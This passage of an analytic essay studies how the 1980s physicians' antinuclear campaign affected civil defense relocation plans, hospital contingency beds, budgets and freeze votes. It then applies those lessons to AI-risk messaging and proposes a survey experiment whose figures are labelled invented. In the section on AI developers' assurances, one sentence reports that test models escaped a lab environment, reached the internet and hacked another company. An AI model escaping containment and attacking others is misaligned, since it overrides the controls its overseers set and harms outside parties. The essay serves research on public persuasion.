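The council was also an unusually receptive audience. At the hearing one member repeated a saying that Cambridge was one of the few cities with its own foreign policy, and every councilor who spoke condemned the plan. By September 1982 the city's lawyers were advising on a proposed commission on nuclear disarmament and peace education, according to a letter from the city manager (Healy, 1982). The hearing probably gave the councilors better arguments for a position that most of them already held.

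### How many places refused

The Crimson called Cambridge the first local government to rebel, but Houston may have done so earlier. The Texas Observer (1980) reported that Texas officials were already warning in July 1980 that it would be unwise for a city and its county to refuse to take part. Southern Exposure's *Duck and Cover* (1982) later listed Houston among the places that had rejected relocation planning, along with San Francisco, Sacramento, Marin County, New York City and Greensboro, North Carolina. The magazine separately describes a refusal by Alexandria, Virginia.

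A FEMA official named Clanahan played down the revolt, saying in The Harvard Crimson's *The Civil Defense Solution* that only 11 of the 3,000 cities taking part had opposed the planning. More cities may have refused after he spoke. The number of cities also understates FEMA's loss, because the eight places named above had about 10 million residents in the 1980 census, or roughly 7 percent of the 150 million people the planners wanted to move.

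Most of the eight were also places where relocation looked least likely to work. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report written for Congress, said that evacuating the corridors from Boston to Washington and from Sacramento to San Diego might be impossible, and six of the eight were in or near those corridors. *The Last Picture Show* (Zuckerman 1982), a reporter's account of FEMA's plans for informing the public, describes a draft plan for New York that would have told drivers when to leave by their ZIP codes and license plates, and people without cars by their birth dates. Near four air bases, however, FEMA had been able to put multi-page evacuation instructions in the telephone book. One of the four was near Marquette, Michigan, where Caldicott gave her 1986 lecture.

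Alexandria's council voted unanimously against a plan to send 94,000 people out of town, 19,000 of them on a six-hour drive over the mountains to Webster Springs, West Virginia. The plan could be rejected on practical grounds, without any medical argument. Webster Springs had fewer than 1,000 residents, and its mayor said that it had two grocery stores and no shelters and that he had not heard a word about the plan.

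Marilyn Braun, who ran emergency management in Greensboro and the surrounding county, spent a year with her assistant studying government civil defense material, much of it FEMA's own, before they began to doubt it. Her office was paying $1,200 a year to store outdated medical supplies and tons of food unfit to eat. Engineers had marked buildings as fallout shelters without improving them. The relocation plan called for moving 360,000 people into six neighboring counties. One of those counties had three doctors, one of whom was about to leave.

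Braun told the public that she could not protect them from nuclear war, and in April 1982 she told a congressional subcommittee the same. She said she had no moral objection to protecting people from nuclear attack and would have been glad to find a way. She fits the redirection hypothesis better than anyone else in this record, since she lost faith in protection and then spoke out politically. But FEMA's documents had changed her mind, and her job gave her a platform that an ordinary householder lacked. She praised PSR as one of several groups that had begun to help educate the public, and she noticed that local clubs and churches, which had once laughed at talks about nuclear war, had "suddenly this year" begun to ask for them.

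Many places that never refused had no plan either. By 1981 officials had drawn up evacuation plans for about 100 of the 400 risk areas, mostly the smaller ones. About 300 had none, compared with the 11 that had refused. Steinmetz (1982) reported in the University of Oregon's student newspaper that a basic plan for Lane County, Oregon, was still in preparation that November. The General Accounting Office (GAO) found that FEMA had concentrated on areas near strategic bases rather than on cities and had not funded several critical parts of the program. Lack of money and staff seems to have delayed relocation planning in far more places than local protest did.

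A city faced almost no penalty for refusing to plan. Clanahan told Cambridge that planning would simply not take place there. The strongest objection to refusal came from the Texas officials, who expected people to flee in a crisis whether or not the city had a plan. Nehnevajsa's 1987 survey supports them, since most Americans said they would leave on their own if war threatened. A council's vote against planning would not keep those people from leaving. The vote made sense as a protest or as a way to correct a false promise, but it did nothing to make a real evacuation safer.

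### Fifty beds for the Pentagon

Doctors could also refuse to take part in the Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System, which the Defense Department started in 1980 to treat casualties from a large overseas war in American civilian hospitals. Two Pentagon officials, Bisgard and Mullaly, explained in *The Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System (CMCHS) in the USA* that the military had time to expand its own hospitals in earlier wars. The planners doubted that it would have time in the next one.

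The Pentagon asked hospitals with more than 150 beds to sign a nonbinding agreement pledging at least 50 staffed beds each, ready within a day or two. It wanted 50,000 civilian beds in 17 cities at first and another 100,000 later. Before the program began, the government auditors' *Implementation of a Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System Should Be Suspended* (GAO, 1979) found basic problems in the report on which the Defense Department planned to build the system. The American Medical Association and the American Hospital Association endorsed the program anyway.

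PSR opposed the plan because it feared that the Pentagon was preparing for a limited nuclear war in Europe that could grow into an all-out one. The Pentagon insisted in March 1982 that it was planning only for conventional war. But its former medical chief, Dr. Moxley, had said that a conventional war could escalate to tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones meant for battlefields, and that planners had to consider this.

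The best account of the refusals comes from two opponents of the plan, a trade union activist and a nurse. Flower and Jacob (1982), in *Making the Unthinkable Appear Routine*, describe how it fared around San Francisco:

- The medical staff at Contra Costa County Hospital declined to take part in September 1981. They wrote that joining would give "tacit approval for the planning of a nuclear war." Flower and Jacob say theirs was the first hospital in the country to oppose the plan formally.
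- The administrator of San Francisco General Hospital was about to sign when unions, Latino community groups, the hospital's junior doctors and others held a rally of almost 100 people. He backed down.
- At Highland, the Alameda County public hospital, the community advisory board voted not to endorse the plan.
- The University of California kept its three large teaching hospitals out after public protest.
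- At Kaiser-Permanente in San Francisco, 90 physicians signed a resolution against taking part after PSR wrote to the chiefs of staff of local hospitals.

Hospitals had reasons for refusing besides nuclear war. The military wanted beds that patients normally occupied, and opponents asked where those patients would go. Public hospitals were already short of staff and facing Medicaid cuts, and many of their patients had nowhere else to go. The Roman Catholic archbishop of San Francisco urged Catholic hospitals to oppose the plan on moral grounds, and at least one withdrew. Cambridge City Hospital in Massachusetts stayed out because joining "could be interpreted as pro-nuclear," a planning board member said (Baughman, 1981, *Hospital Rejects War Injury Plan*).

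PSR had some influence here, but accounts differ on how much. *Doctors Obstructing Plans for Combat Medical Care*, published by the Association of the United States Army, complained that PSR was persuading hospitals to stay out "with some success." Flower and Jacob, who sided with PSR, thought it did little to organize anyone except doctors. They gave most of the credit to unions and neighborhood groups, to which one of them belonged. The Kaiser resolution is the clearest result of PSR's work.

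Many hospitals joined, and by October 1981 they had pledged 19,000 beds. The Harvard Crimson gave a higher and presumably later count of 366 hospitals and 30,932 beds, an average of 85 beds each and about three-fifths of the first target. Brigham and Women's Hospital, where both Bernard Lown and Herbert Abrams worked, also joined. It is unclear whether Stanford did. Flower and Jacob say it voted not to join, while the Crimson reports that its board promised to provide whatever beds it could but would not commit to a number.

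Nobody seems to have published a total of the hospitals that refused. Flower and Jacob's account suggests that publicity mattered more than medical opinion. Administrators of private hospitals often signed, sometimes without telling their staff, while public hospitals faced boards, unions and reporters. One Berkeley administrator declined because he expected "trouble from the community."

The hospital plan is a fair test of Howard Brody's proposal that doctors withhold their cooperation from war planning. It is a much weaker test of the redirection hypothesis because the beds were for soldiers wounded abroad, so people could oppose the plan without giving up hope of protecting their families at home.

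### What Congress paid for

The civil defense budget is a natural place to look for the effect of the physicians' campaign on national policy. Blanchard and Kiser's figures, in the dollars of the time, show that Congress had been cutting civil defense requests for thirty years before it cut Reagan's first big request by two-fifths. Opponents could cite that cut as a sign of the campaign's influence, but it continued the earlier pattern.

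| Budget | Requested | Congress provided | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First federal program, 1951 | $403 million | $31.75 million | 8% |
| Kennedy's shelter program, 1961 | $207 million | $207 million | 100% |
| Johnson's first year | $358 million | $105.2 million | 29% |
| Fiscal year 1977 | $76 million | $87 million | 114% |
| Fiscal year 1983 | $252 million | $147.8 million | 59% |
| Fiscal year 1984 | $253 million | $169 million | 67% |

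One reason for the 1951 cut was that the Korean War had begun to stabilize. Another was that the House members in charge of spending thought shelters were a job for states and citizens. The civil defense director had also given an off-the-cuff estimate of $300 billion for a complete system and could not say how many lives it would save. None of these reasons involved doctors. The agency then asked for the same $250 million for shelters three years running, and Congress refused each time.

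Congress was fairly receptive to Reagan's civil defense requests. Spending grew after inflation by about 6 percent in fiscal year 1983 and about 9 percent in fiscal year 1984, the years when the physicians were most active. The lowest appropriation on record, in constant dollars, was for fiscal year 1980, when PSR was still small.

Civil defense spending would have risen much faster if Congress had approved FEMA's 1983 request, which implied real growth of 70 percent. Congress cut the request even though it was approving most of the president's military buildup at the time. The House Appropriations Committee said it still thought an increased civil defense effort was important but did not believe that crisis relocation would work.

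The committee agreed with Braun and the Alexandria council that the evacuation plan was unworkable, but it rejected the physicians' larger claim that preparing for nuclear war was futile. According to the Center for Defense Information, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the White House budget office had reservations about the program's cost before Reagan announced it.

### From relocation to all hazards

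After the 1983 budget fight, FEMA used its next request to introduce an all-hazard approach called the Integrated Emergency Management System. The 205 federally paid state planners would now help localities plan for any hazard that gave people time to leave. Surveyors would look for buildings that could withstand hurricanes as well as keep out fallout.

The chairmen of two House subcommittees said that FEMA had changed words and names but not the substance of a program that was still mainly about nuclear war. The Senate Armed Services Committee had the opposite worry, and warned FEMA not to spend money meant for attack preparedness in ways that might be incompatible with it.

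Blanchard's account of the new system as a response to critics is the best official evidence that the opposition changed something. But the idea of planning for attacks and natural disasters together was at least ten years old. The Nixon administration had officially combined the two in 1972. For fiscal year 1977, the White House budget office restricted federal money to attack planning. State and local officials disliked this so much that they pressed for a single emergency agency, which became FEMA. In December 1981, before FEMA's big request reached Congress, lawmakers explicitly allowed civil defense money to be spent on peacetime disasters. The critics probably hastened a change that many local officials already wanted.

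Crisis relocation has no clear end date. In April 1986 Kiser still described it as the government's main means of protecting the population. Evacuation planning continued under the new system, with hurricanes and reactor accidents added to the reasons for evacuating. A town that had refused to plan for nuclear war could accept the new version without contradicting itself, and Blanchard reports that by July 1983 it was widely accepted in the communities where it had started.

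### The freeze at the polls and in Congress

PSR had about 4,000 physician members in April 1981, about one in 90 active U.S. doctors. By the middle of the decade it had more than 20,000 members, though not all were practicing physicians. Caldicott had been giving much the same lecture since 1978, so the lecture alone does not explain why most of this growth came after Reagan took office. Some of the later growth may have come from PSR's size, since a larger organization can send out more speakers and recruit faster.

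The huge rally in New York in June 1982 coincided with a United Nations special session on disarmament. Doctors marched alongside religious groups, unions, and peace organizations much older than the revived PSR. Many people were willing to give up a day for the cause, but the size of the crowd is not evidence of whether physicians' lectures on burns had brought them there.

Voting took less effort, and many more people did it. Wisconsin voters approved a freeze resolution in September 1982. In November, voters in eight more states, including California, Massachusetts and Michigan, also approved one, while Arizona voters rejected theirs. About 60 percent of the votes cast in these states favored the freeze, compared with the 77 percent of poll respondents who supported a mutual freeze. Some respondents may have changed their minds once opponents began to campaign, and midterm voters differ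 from the public as a whole.

In August 1982, the House rejected a nuclear freeze resolution, 204 to 202. It passed one in May 1983, 278 to 149, after adding a provision that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow. The same month, it voted to release money for the MX, a large new missile that freeze supporters particularly opposed. The Senate set the freeze aside that October, 58 to 40. Even if it had passed, the resolution would only have advised the president to negotiate, so members of Congress could vote for it and still legally fund the MX.

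The freeze then faded as a national issue. Walter Mondale endorsed it when he ran for president in 1984 and lost 49 states to Reagan, though the economy and Reagan's popularity mattered more to the outcome. In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE, an older peace group. That December Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to eliminate a class of missiles, which went further than a freeze on those weapons. The movement's admirers credit it with pushing Reagan toward talks, but this is hard to prove because most of the progress came after Gorbachev took power in 1985, when the American movement was already shrinking.

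The freeze campaign is therefore strong evidence for the third step of the hypothesis, that demand led to action, at least in the modest form of votes and one very large march. But most people favored a freeze before the campaign began, so organizers mainly gave them a way to act on that opinion.

### Britain and Hard Rock

In Britain, local councils stopped a national civil defense exercise, at least for a time, by refusing to take part. The Conservative government had planned the large exercise, called Hard Rock, for the autumn of 1982. About 20 of the 54 county councils in England and Wales declined to join, and ministers called it off in July. Most of those councils had Labour majorities, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Britain's main antinuclear group, had lobbied them hard to refuse.

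More than a third of British counties refused, compared with a tiny fraction of American cities by FEMA's count. British opponents had the backing of a political party that was moving nationally toward giving up British nuclear weapons, while American city councils had no such party position to follow. The British government had also put its advice on public sale in *Protect and Survive*, whereas FEMA was holding back its newspaper supplements for a crisis.

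Refusal was also more effective against an exercise than against a plan. A national rehearsal makes little sense with a third of the counties missing, whereas FEMA could go on working with other cities when Cambridge refused to plan. A British councilor could therefore reasonably believe that his vote would help stop an exercise. American audiences seldom had grounds for that sense of collective efficacy.

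British doctors had been organizing against nuclear weapons since 1980, but the country's strongest medical statement, the British Medical Association's report, came out in March 1983. That was eight months after ministers canceled Hard Rock, so the report cannot have caused the councils' refusals. The councils' victory was brief, because the government soon made regulations requiring them to plan for civil defense and take part in exercises.

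### What is left for the doctors to explain

Blanchard names five causes of American civil defense policy: international crises, the quality of the agency's leadership and planning, support in Congress, the president's interest, and defense policy. He does not include public persuasion, but his list fits most of the record, including the 1951 cuts, the spending after the 1961 Berlin crisis, and the long decline while Lyndon Johnson was occupied with Vietnam.

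The omission is weaker evidence against the physicians than it looks, because Blanchard based his list mainly on a study of 1945 to 1974, when the antinuclear movement was mostly small. He also worked for the agency under attack, and its planners had little reason to say that protesters had changed their program. The physicians could also have contributed to one of his five causes by making members of Congress more doubtful. Blanchard himself suggests that Johnson and his defense secretary may have tired of giving peace and religious groups something to protest.

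Day and Waitzkin's history of doctors' part in the debate, *Medical profession and nuclear war*, raises a more serious difficulty. Medical activism faded during the Vietnam War and surged in the early 1980s, which fits their finding that doctors respond to policies that make war seem more likely. If so, the same policies that filled PSR's meetings also frightened voters, councilors and members of Congress directly. Any parallel rise in PSR membership and freeze votes would then have a common cause.

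Without the doctors' campaign, the Alexandria council would still have seen 19,000 people assigned to a town of 1,000, and Kistiakowsky would still have testified in Cambridge. Congress would very probably have cut Reagan's request, as it had cut most requests before his, and Wisconsin would probably still have voted for the freeze. But 90 doctors at Kaiser might never have signed a resolution, and the Pentagon would have met less resistance from medical staffs.

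FEMA's own officials thought the physicians were influencing public opinion. James Holton, its director of public affairs, told Zuckerman that people who would once have been in the middle of the road now felt "a kind of almost blind revulsion" at anything to do with nuclear war. He blamed the mass demonstrations in Europe, a meeting of American Catholic bishops, and groups like PSR, and said the agency would have to work quietly for the time being. Holton had some reason to exaggerate the campaigners' influence, since blaming them was easier than admitting that a plan was unconvincing, but he had no reason to flatter PSR and was describing his own agency's response.

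Holton's complaint also fits the hypothesis better than any budget figure does. He said these people agreed that everyone must do everything possible to prevent a nuclear war but would not consider what to do if one came. That is roughly the attitude PSR wanted to create. Holton could not say how many of them had wanted prevention just as much before they stopped listening to him, but the freeze polls suggest that most had.

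## What the case implies for messages about AI risk

Most Americans already wanted nuclear arms control before the physicians spoke to them, and people who write about AI risk face a similar public. Large majorities tell pollsters that the danger deserves attention, few act on it, and campaigners disagree about how bluntly to warn the rest. The nuclear record gives limited support to messages that tell people they cannot protect themselves and then offer a collective action they believe can work. Nobody seems to have tested that combination for AI.

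### Three kinds of message

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made one of the bluntest cases for collective action in their 2025 book about superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neither a household nor a country could protect itself from the outcome in the title. In *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the book's website, the campaign argues that lawmakers cannot simply "pass a law inside their own country to protect their own people," because developers elsewhere would carry on, so it wants an international treaty. The physicians made the same argument about nuclear war, but the outcome predicted here is worse, since 93 million Americans survived even in Abrams's full-scale nuclear war scenario.

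Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that asks readers to contact their representatives and pledge to march in Washington. The march will happen only if 100,000 people pledge, "so you can be sure your presence will count." That condition removes one problem with Caldicott's plan for five million people to occupy Congress, because marchers know they will be part of a large crowd. This should raise collective efficacy. It does less for political efficacy, because Congress would hardly notice one extra person among 100,000, and a single pledge decides whether the march happens only if exactly 99,999 other people have signed.

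ControlAI, a group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, asks for less. Its *How You Can Help* pairs a warning of extinction with tasks such as writing to a lawmaker, which it says takes one to three minutes. Sandman and Valenti recommended a similar first step. ControlAI pays popular video makers to reach an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one paid YouTube collaboration drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on the group's own channel drew about 8,000 in total in 2025 and 2026. Those figures measure reach, and watching a video takes even less effort than signing a petition.

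Most advice about personal steps concerns work. Colleges, employers and officials tell workers to learn new skills, or to learn to use AI, before it takes over their jobs. Many people seem to have accepted this. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study by people who want to mobilize the public on AI, found that focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. Participants often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Household preparation is a smaller theme, and the best-known examples are the private bunkers of the very rich, which The Independent describes as part of a wish to escape disasters in general.

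AI developers' assurances are vaguer than FEMA's promise that four in five Americans would survive. Companies say they test their systems and add safeguards before release, but they don't usually quantify the protection. Their statements have also become less reassuring. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company. A week later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies might have to pace AI development so that society had time to "harden" (Gold 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). FEMA's director never told Congress anything comparable about crisis relocation.

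### A collective demand from inside the industry

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of fewer than 200 words. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

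The statement had 1,134 signers on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted on GitHub. The programmer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324 in early August. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement, while Meta declined to comment. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the company's approval is not independent evidence of the statement's influence.

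In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by competing, whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if they held back together. The nuclear freeze addressed this problem because neither superpower would have had to stop first. But the freeze would have stopped testing and production, whereas the lab employees asked only for the means to slow down later. A 2025 letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on superintelligence is a closer parallel to the freeze. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described it.

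The modest request attracted signers who disagreed with one another. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought it also helped that the text did not spell out the threat to human existence. Moderate campaigners and MIRI have long argued about how plainly to describe the risk. According to Astral Codex Ten, the moderates want to keep academics, companies and officials listening, while MIRI believes the public is tired of cautious wording and might rise up if someone made the case plainly. The lab employees' letter supports the moderates' view of people inside the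 companies, but it is little evidence about the public.

Like the American College of Physicians' 1982 paper, the statement gives ordinary readers nothing to do, and only people who work for an AI company can sign it. These employees are better placed to act than PSR's doctors were, because they do the work that they think may have to slow down. But while Brody asked doctors to refuse to help with civil defense plans, the statement does not commit signers to refuse any work.

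Nobody seems to have measured how the statement affected public opinion. Polls taken before and after it would have had the same problem as the polls on *The Day After*, because OpenAI's disclosure had been in the news for a week.

### What AI risk messages have changed

The largest experiments on AI messages have found that frightening headlines raise people's estimate of the danger a little. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some saw five headlines about existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take away its power. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group saw none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points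 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third, the rise was 0.31, but it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

Participants remained more worried about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they saw. The researchers also asked whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign one. The article gives results only for beliefs about risks and benefits, but the data are public, so someone could check whether participants who saw the existential headlines were more willing to sign.

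The closest thing to a before-and-after survey of Caldicott's audiences is a survey of one of Soares's. At Harvard in March 2026, he gave a 13-minute talk about the book, spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares 2026) compares the answers of 89 people surveyed before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent.

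Sixty-one percent of people did not change their estimate of the danger. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, which fits the finding that less-educated viewers reacted most to *The Day After*. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. There was no comparison group, the speaker was one of the two researchers, and people who left early could not answer the second survey. Even taken at face value, the results cover only the size of the danger and its priority, not whether anyone could do anything about it or whether respondents intended to.

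Agreement also had little room to grow, because 93 percent of the audience had agreed with the priority statement before the talk. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 percent agreed with the same statement, not far below the 77 percent who had supported a nuclear freeze. But as with the freeze, people can agree without seeing the issue as urgent. When the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

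One experiment bears on assurances. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's possible power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The evidence for the first change is very strong. The second is less certain, because people answered different questions about testing before and after reading, and the later questions may have led to more doubtful answers. The experiment did not test the reverse, whether a company's assurance makes people want less regulation, and nobody else seems to have tested this with an assurance from a company or a government.

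Smaller studies add little. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading articles on AI safety, but the change was too small to be sure of. In a pilot experiment that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, 80 percent of participants said that about three minutes of material on catastrophic risk had made them more supportive of federal AI regulation. But the participants were judging their own change in opinion, and people who have just read a warning may well give the answer the writer seems to want.

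Trippenbach and colleagues came nearest to asking about action, because they wanted to know which messages would make people likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, messages about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall.

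This method ranks messages against one another, so it cannot show whether even the best one would get anybody to write a letter. It also cannot show why the extinction messages did badly. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death and have trouble relating to a danger nobody has experienced. People might also have found the messages implausible, or doubted that a petition could help. The researchers count *The Day After* as a success in changing opinion and policy, but surveys found that viewers thought more about nuclear war without changing their views on arms control.

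### When denying private protection might help

The nuclear case and the climate experiments suggest that telling people a private remedy will fail may lead some of them to demand prevention, if they had faith in the remedy to begin with and also hear of a collective action that they think can work and that their own effort would help. In the 1980s most Americans already lacked faith in shelters, while survivalists doubted that politics could work.

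By this reasoning, telling people that private measures won't protect them should have almost no effect in a message about extinction. Hardly anyone thinks a stocked basement would save them from a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky and Soares are telling most readers something they would assume anyway. If their message works, it is probably by making the danger seem real or the treaty seem possible. Job loss is different, because the focus groups suggest that many workers believe retraining will protect them. If redirection happens anywhere in the AI debate, it is more likely to happen over job loss.

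The opposing view is that such messages cause fatalism or distrust. A person who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, and who doubts that rival governments would keep a treaty, may reasonably stop thinking about the subject. In the 1980s, high-school seniors who expected annihilation took less interest in politics than others did. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) found that people who learned that a government was using AI felt less in control, even if they thought it made services more efficient. Greater awareness of the problems also lowered their trust in institutions and support for using more AI in government.

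Fatalism may be a bigger problem for campaigners than distrust. In Marsh's research on protest, the people readiest to act combined low trust in government with a strong belief that they could influence politics. In the five-country survey, 42 percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, against 33 percent who thought they did. A message that lowers trust and also shows people how to affect a decision could bring some of these distrustful people to a meeting, while one that only lowers trust would probably leave them angry but inactive.

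Another objection is that personal and collective steps can support each other, in which case a campaigner who attacks the personal ones loses potential recruits. The writer Douglas Rushkoff told The Independent that "successful prepping is a team sport," since a family's survival depends on its neighbors'. A worker who goes to an evening class will meet others with the same worry, and a union that bargains for retraining can also lobby for regulation. Climate experiments have found that personal steps can either raise or lower support for collective ones, but people who learned how little an easy remedy would achieve still liked it and also supported a tax. A writer can therefore say that retraining will help some workers and will not help many others, without calling it useless.

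Several differences between the two threats weaken any inference from one to the other. People in 1983 knew what a nuclear weapon had done to Hiroshima, but nobody has seen an AI take control of a country, so a speaker on AI has to spend more effort on whether the danger is real. People use AI every day and many like it, whereas the public had no everyday use for nuclear weapons. The freeze involved two governments and weapons that satellites could largely count, while an agreement on AI would have to cover many companies and countries and work done inside data centers. "AI risk" also covers harms as different as a lost job and human extinction, and a personal step that is hopeless against one may be sensible against another. Finally, the people warning about AI include people building it, whereas PSR and FEMA's evacuation planners were separate groups.

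### An experiment with four groups

Researchers could adapt to AI the test that nobody seems to have run on shelters, varying both what people read about a private remedy and whether they read about a collective action. The best subject is retraining, because many people seem to believe in it. Everyone would first read the same opening:

AI companies expect their systems to do more of the work that people now do at a computer. Some employers may need fewer people as a result.

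The next paragraph would vary. Half the participants would read that the private remedy can work:

> You can take steps to protect yourself. Workers who learn new skills, including how to use AI, can often move into jobs that still need people. Many courses are free and take a few hours a week.

The other half would read that it may not:

> You may not be able to protect yourself. Retraining can take months or years, and AI systems may learn to do the new work before you find a job. Many workers who retrain will face the same problem again.

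Both paragraphs are defensible as far as anyone knows, and the researchers should tell participants afterward that they read only one side. Half of each group would then read about a collective action:

> Voters can ask for more time. Over 1,200 employees of AI companies have asked the US government to support international tools for pacing AI development. You can ask your representative to support these tools. It takes two minutes, and congressional offices count the messages they get from constituents.

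The remaining participants would read a paragraph of the same length about how offices adopted spreadsheets. Everyone would see the same two links on the last page, one to a ready-made letter to their representative and one to a free course.

The main outcome would be whether a person sends the letter. The researchers should also ask separately about belief in retraining, political efficacy, collective efficacy, worry, trust in developers and support for the policy, to check whether the messages changed the beliefs they were meant to change. If the paragraph on voters did not raise political efficacy, for example, the experiment would not have tested the condition that matters most. Asking about belief in retraining a week beforehand would show whether denying that it will work mainly affects people who had believed in it. A second survey a month later would show whether any change had lasted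 longer than the worry that followed *The Day After*.

The table gives invented figures for the share of people who send the letter, to show how the possible results would differ.

| If this account is right | Retraining works, no action named | Retraining fails, no action named | Retraining works, action named | Retraining fails, action named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial helps only with a collective action | 10% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
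| Denial makes people fatalistic | 10% | 5% | 20% | 15% |
| Denial has no effect | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, denial adds nothing without a named action and 5 percentage points with one. Showing that the action makes the difference requires comparing those two effects, which takes more people than comparing two groups. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about 7.85 times the sum of the four groups' values of *p*(1 − *p*), divided by the square of the difference, where *p* is the share of a group who send the letter. Here that is 7.85 × 0.5275 ÷ 0.05², or about 1,660 people per group and 6,600 in all. Hou and colleagues discarded about 9 percent of their responses because people failed a reading test, so researchers should recruit about 7,300.

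If denial had opposite effects in the two settings, the experiment could be much smaller. For example, if denial lowered the rate from 15 to 10 percent without a named action and raised it from 20 to 25 percent with one, the two effects would differ by 10 points. About 450 people per group would be enough to detect that difference.

Recent experiments on other policy messages suggest that researchers should plan for the smaller effect. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote stories with an AI system about how a policy problem might affect their own lives. Compared with writing about something unrelated, this raised support for protecting satellites from cyberattack by 0.67 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.10, which was not distinguishable from zero. With about 300 people in each group, the study could reliably detect an effect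 of roughly 0.23, but a rise from 20 to 25 percent in letters sent is equivalent to only about 0.12. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested climate messages on 1,654 people and found no significant effect on policy support or willingness to donate compared with a plain report of the facts. That study could also easily have missed an effect as small as 0.12.

A sample of 7,300 is large but realistic, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people for their three experiments. A bigger sample would not fix one weakness in the design, however. If more people sent the letter after reading that retraining works, the reason could be that the gloomy paragraph made people give up or that the hopeful one made them feel capable of acting in general. A fifth group that read about the collective action and nothing about retraining would help separate these explanations, but it would require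 another 1,660 people.

If the two groups who read about the letter sent it equally often, campaigners would have no reason to discourage workers from retraining, which some workers may need.
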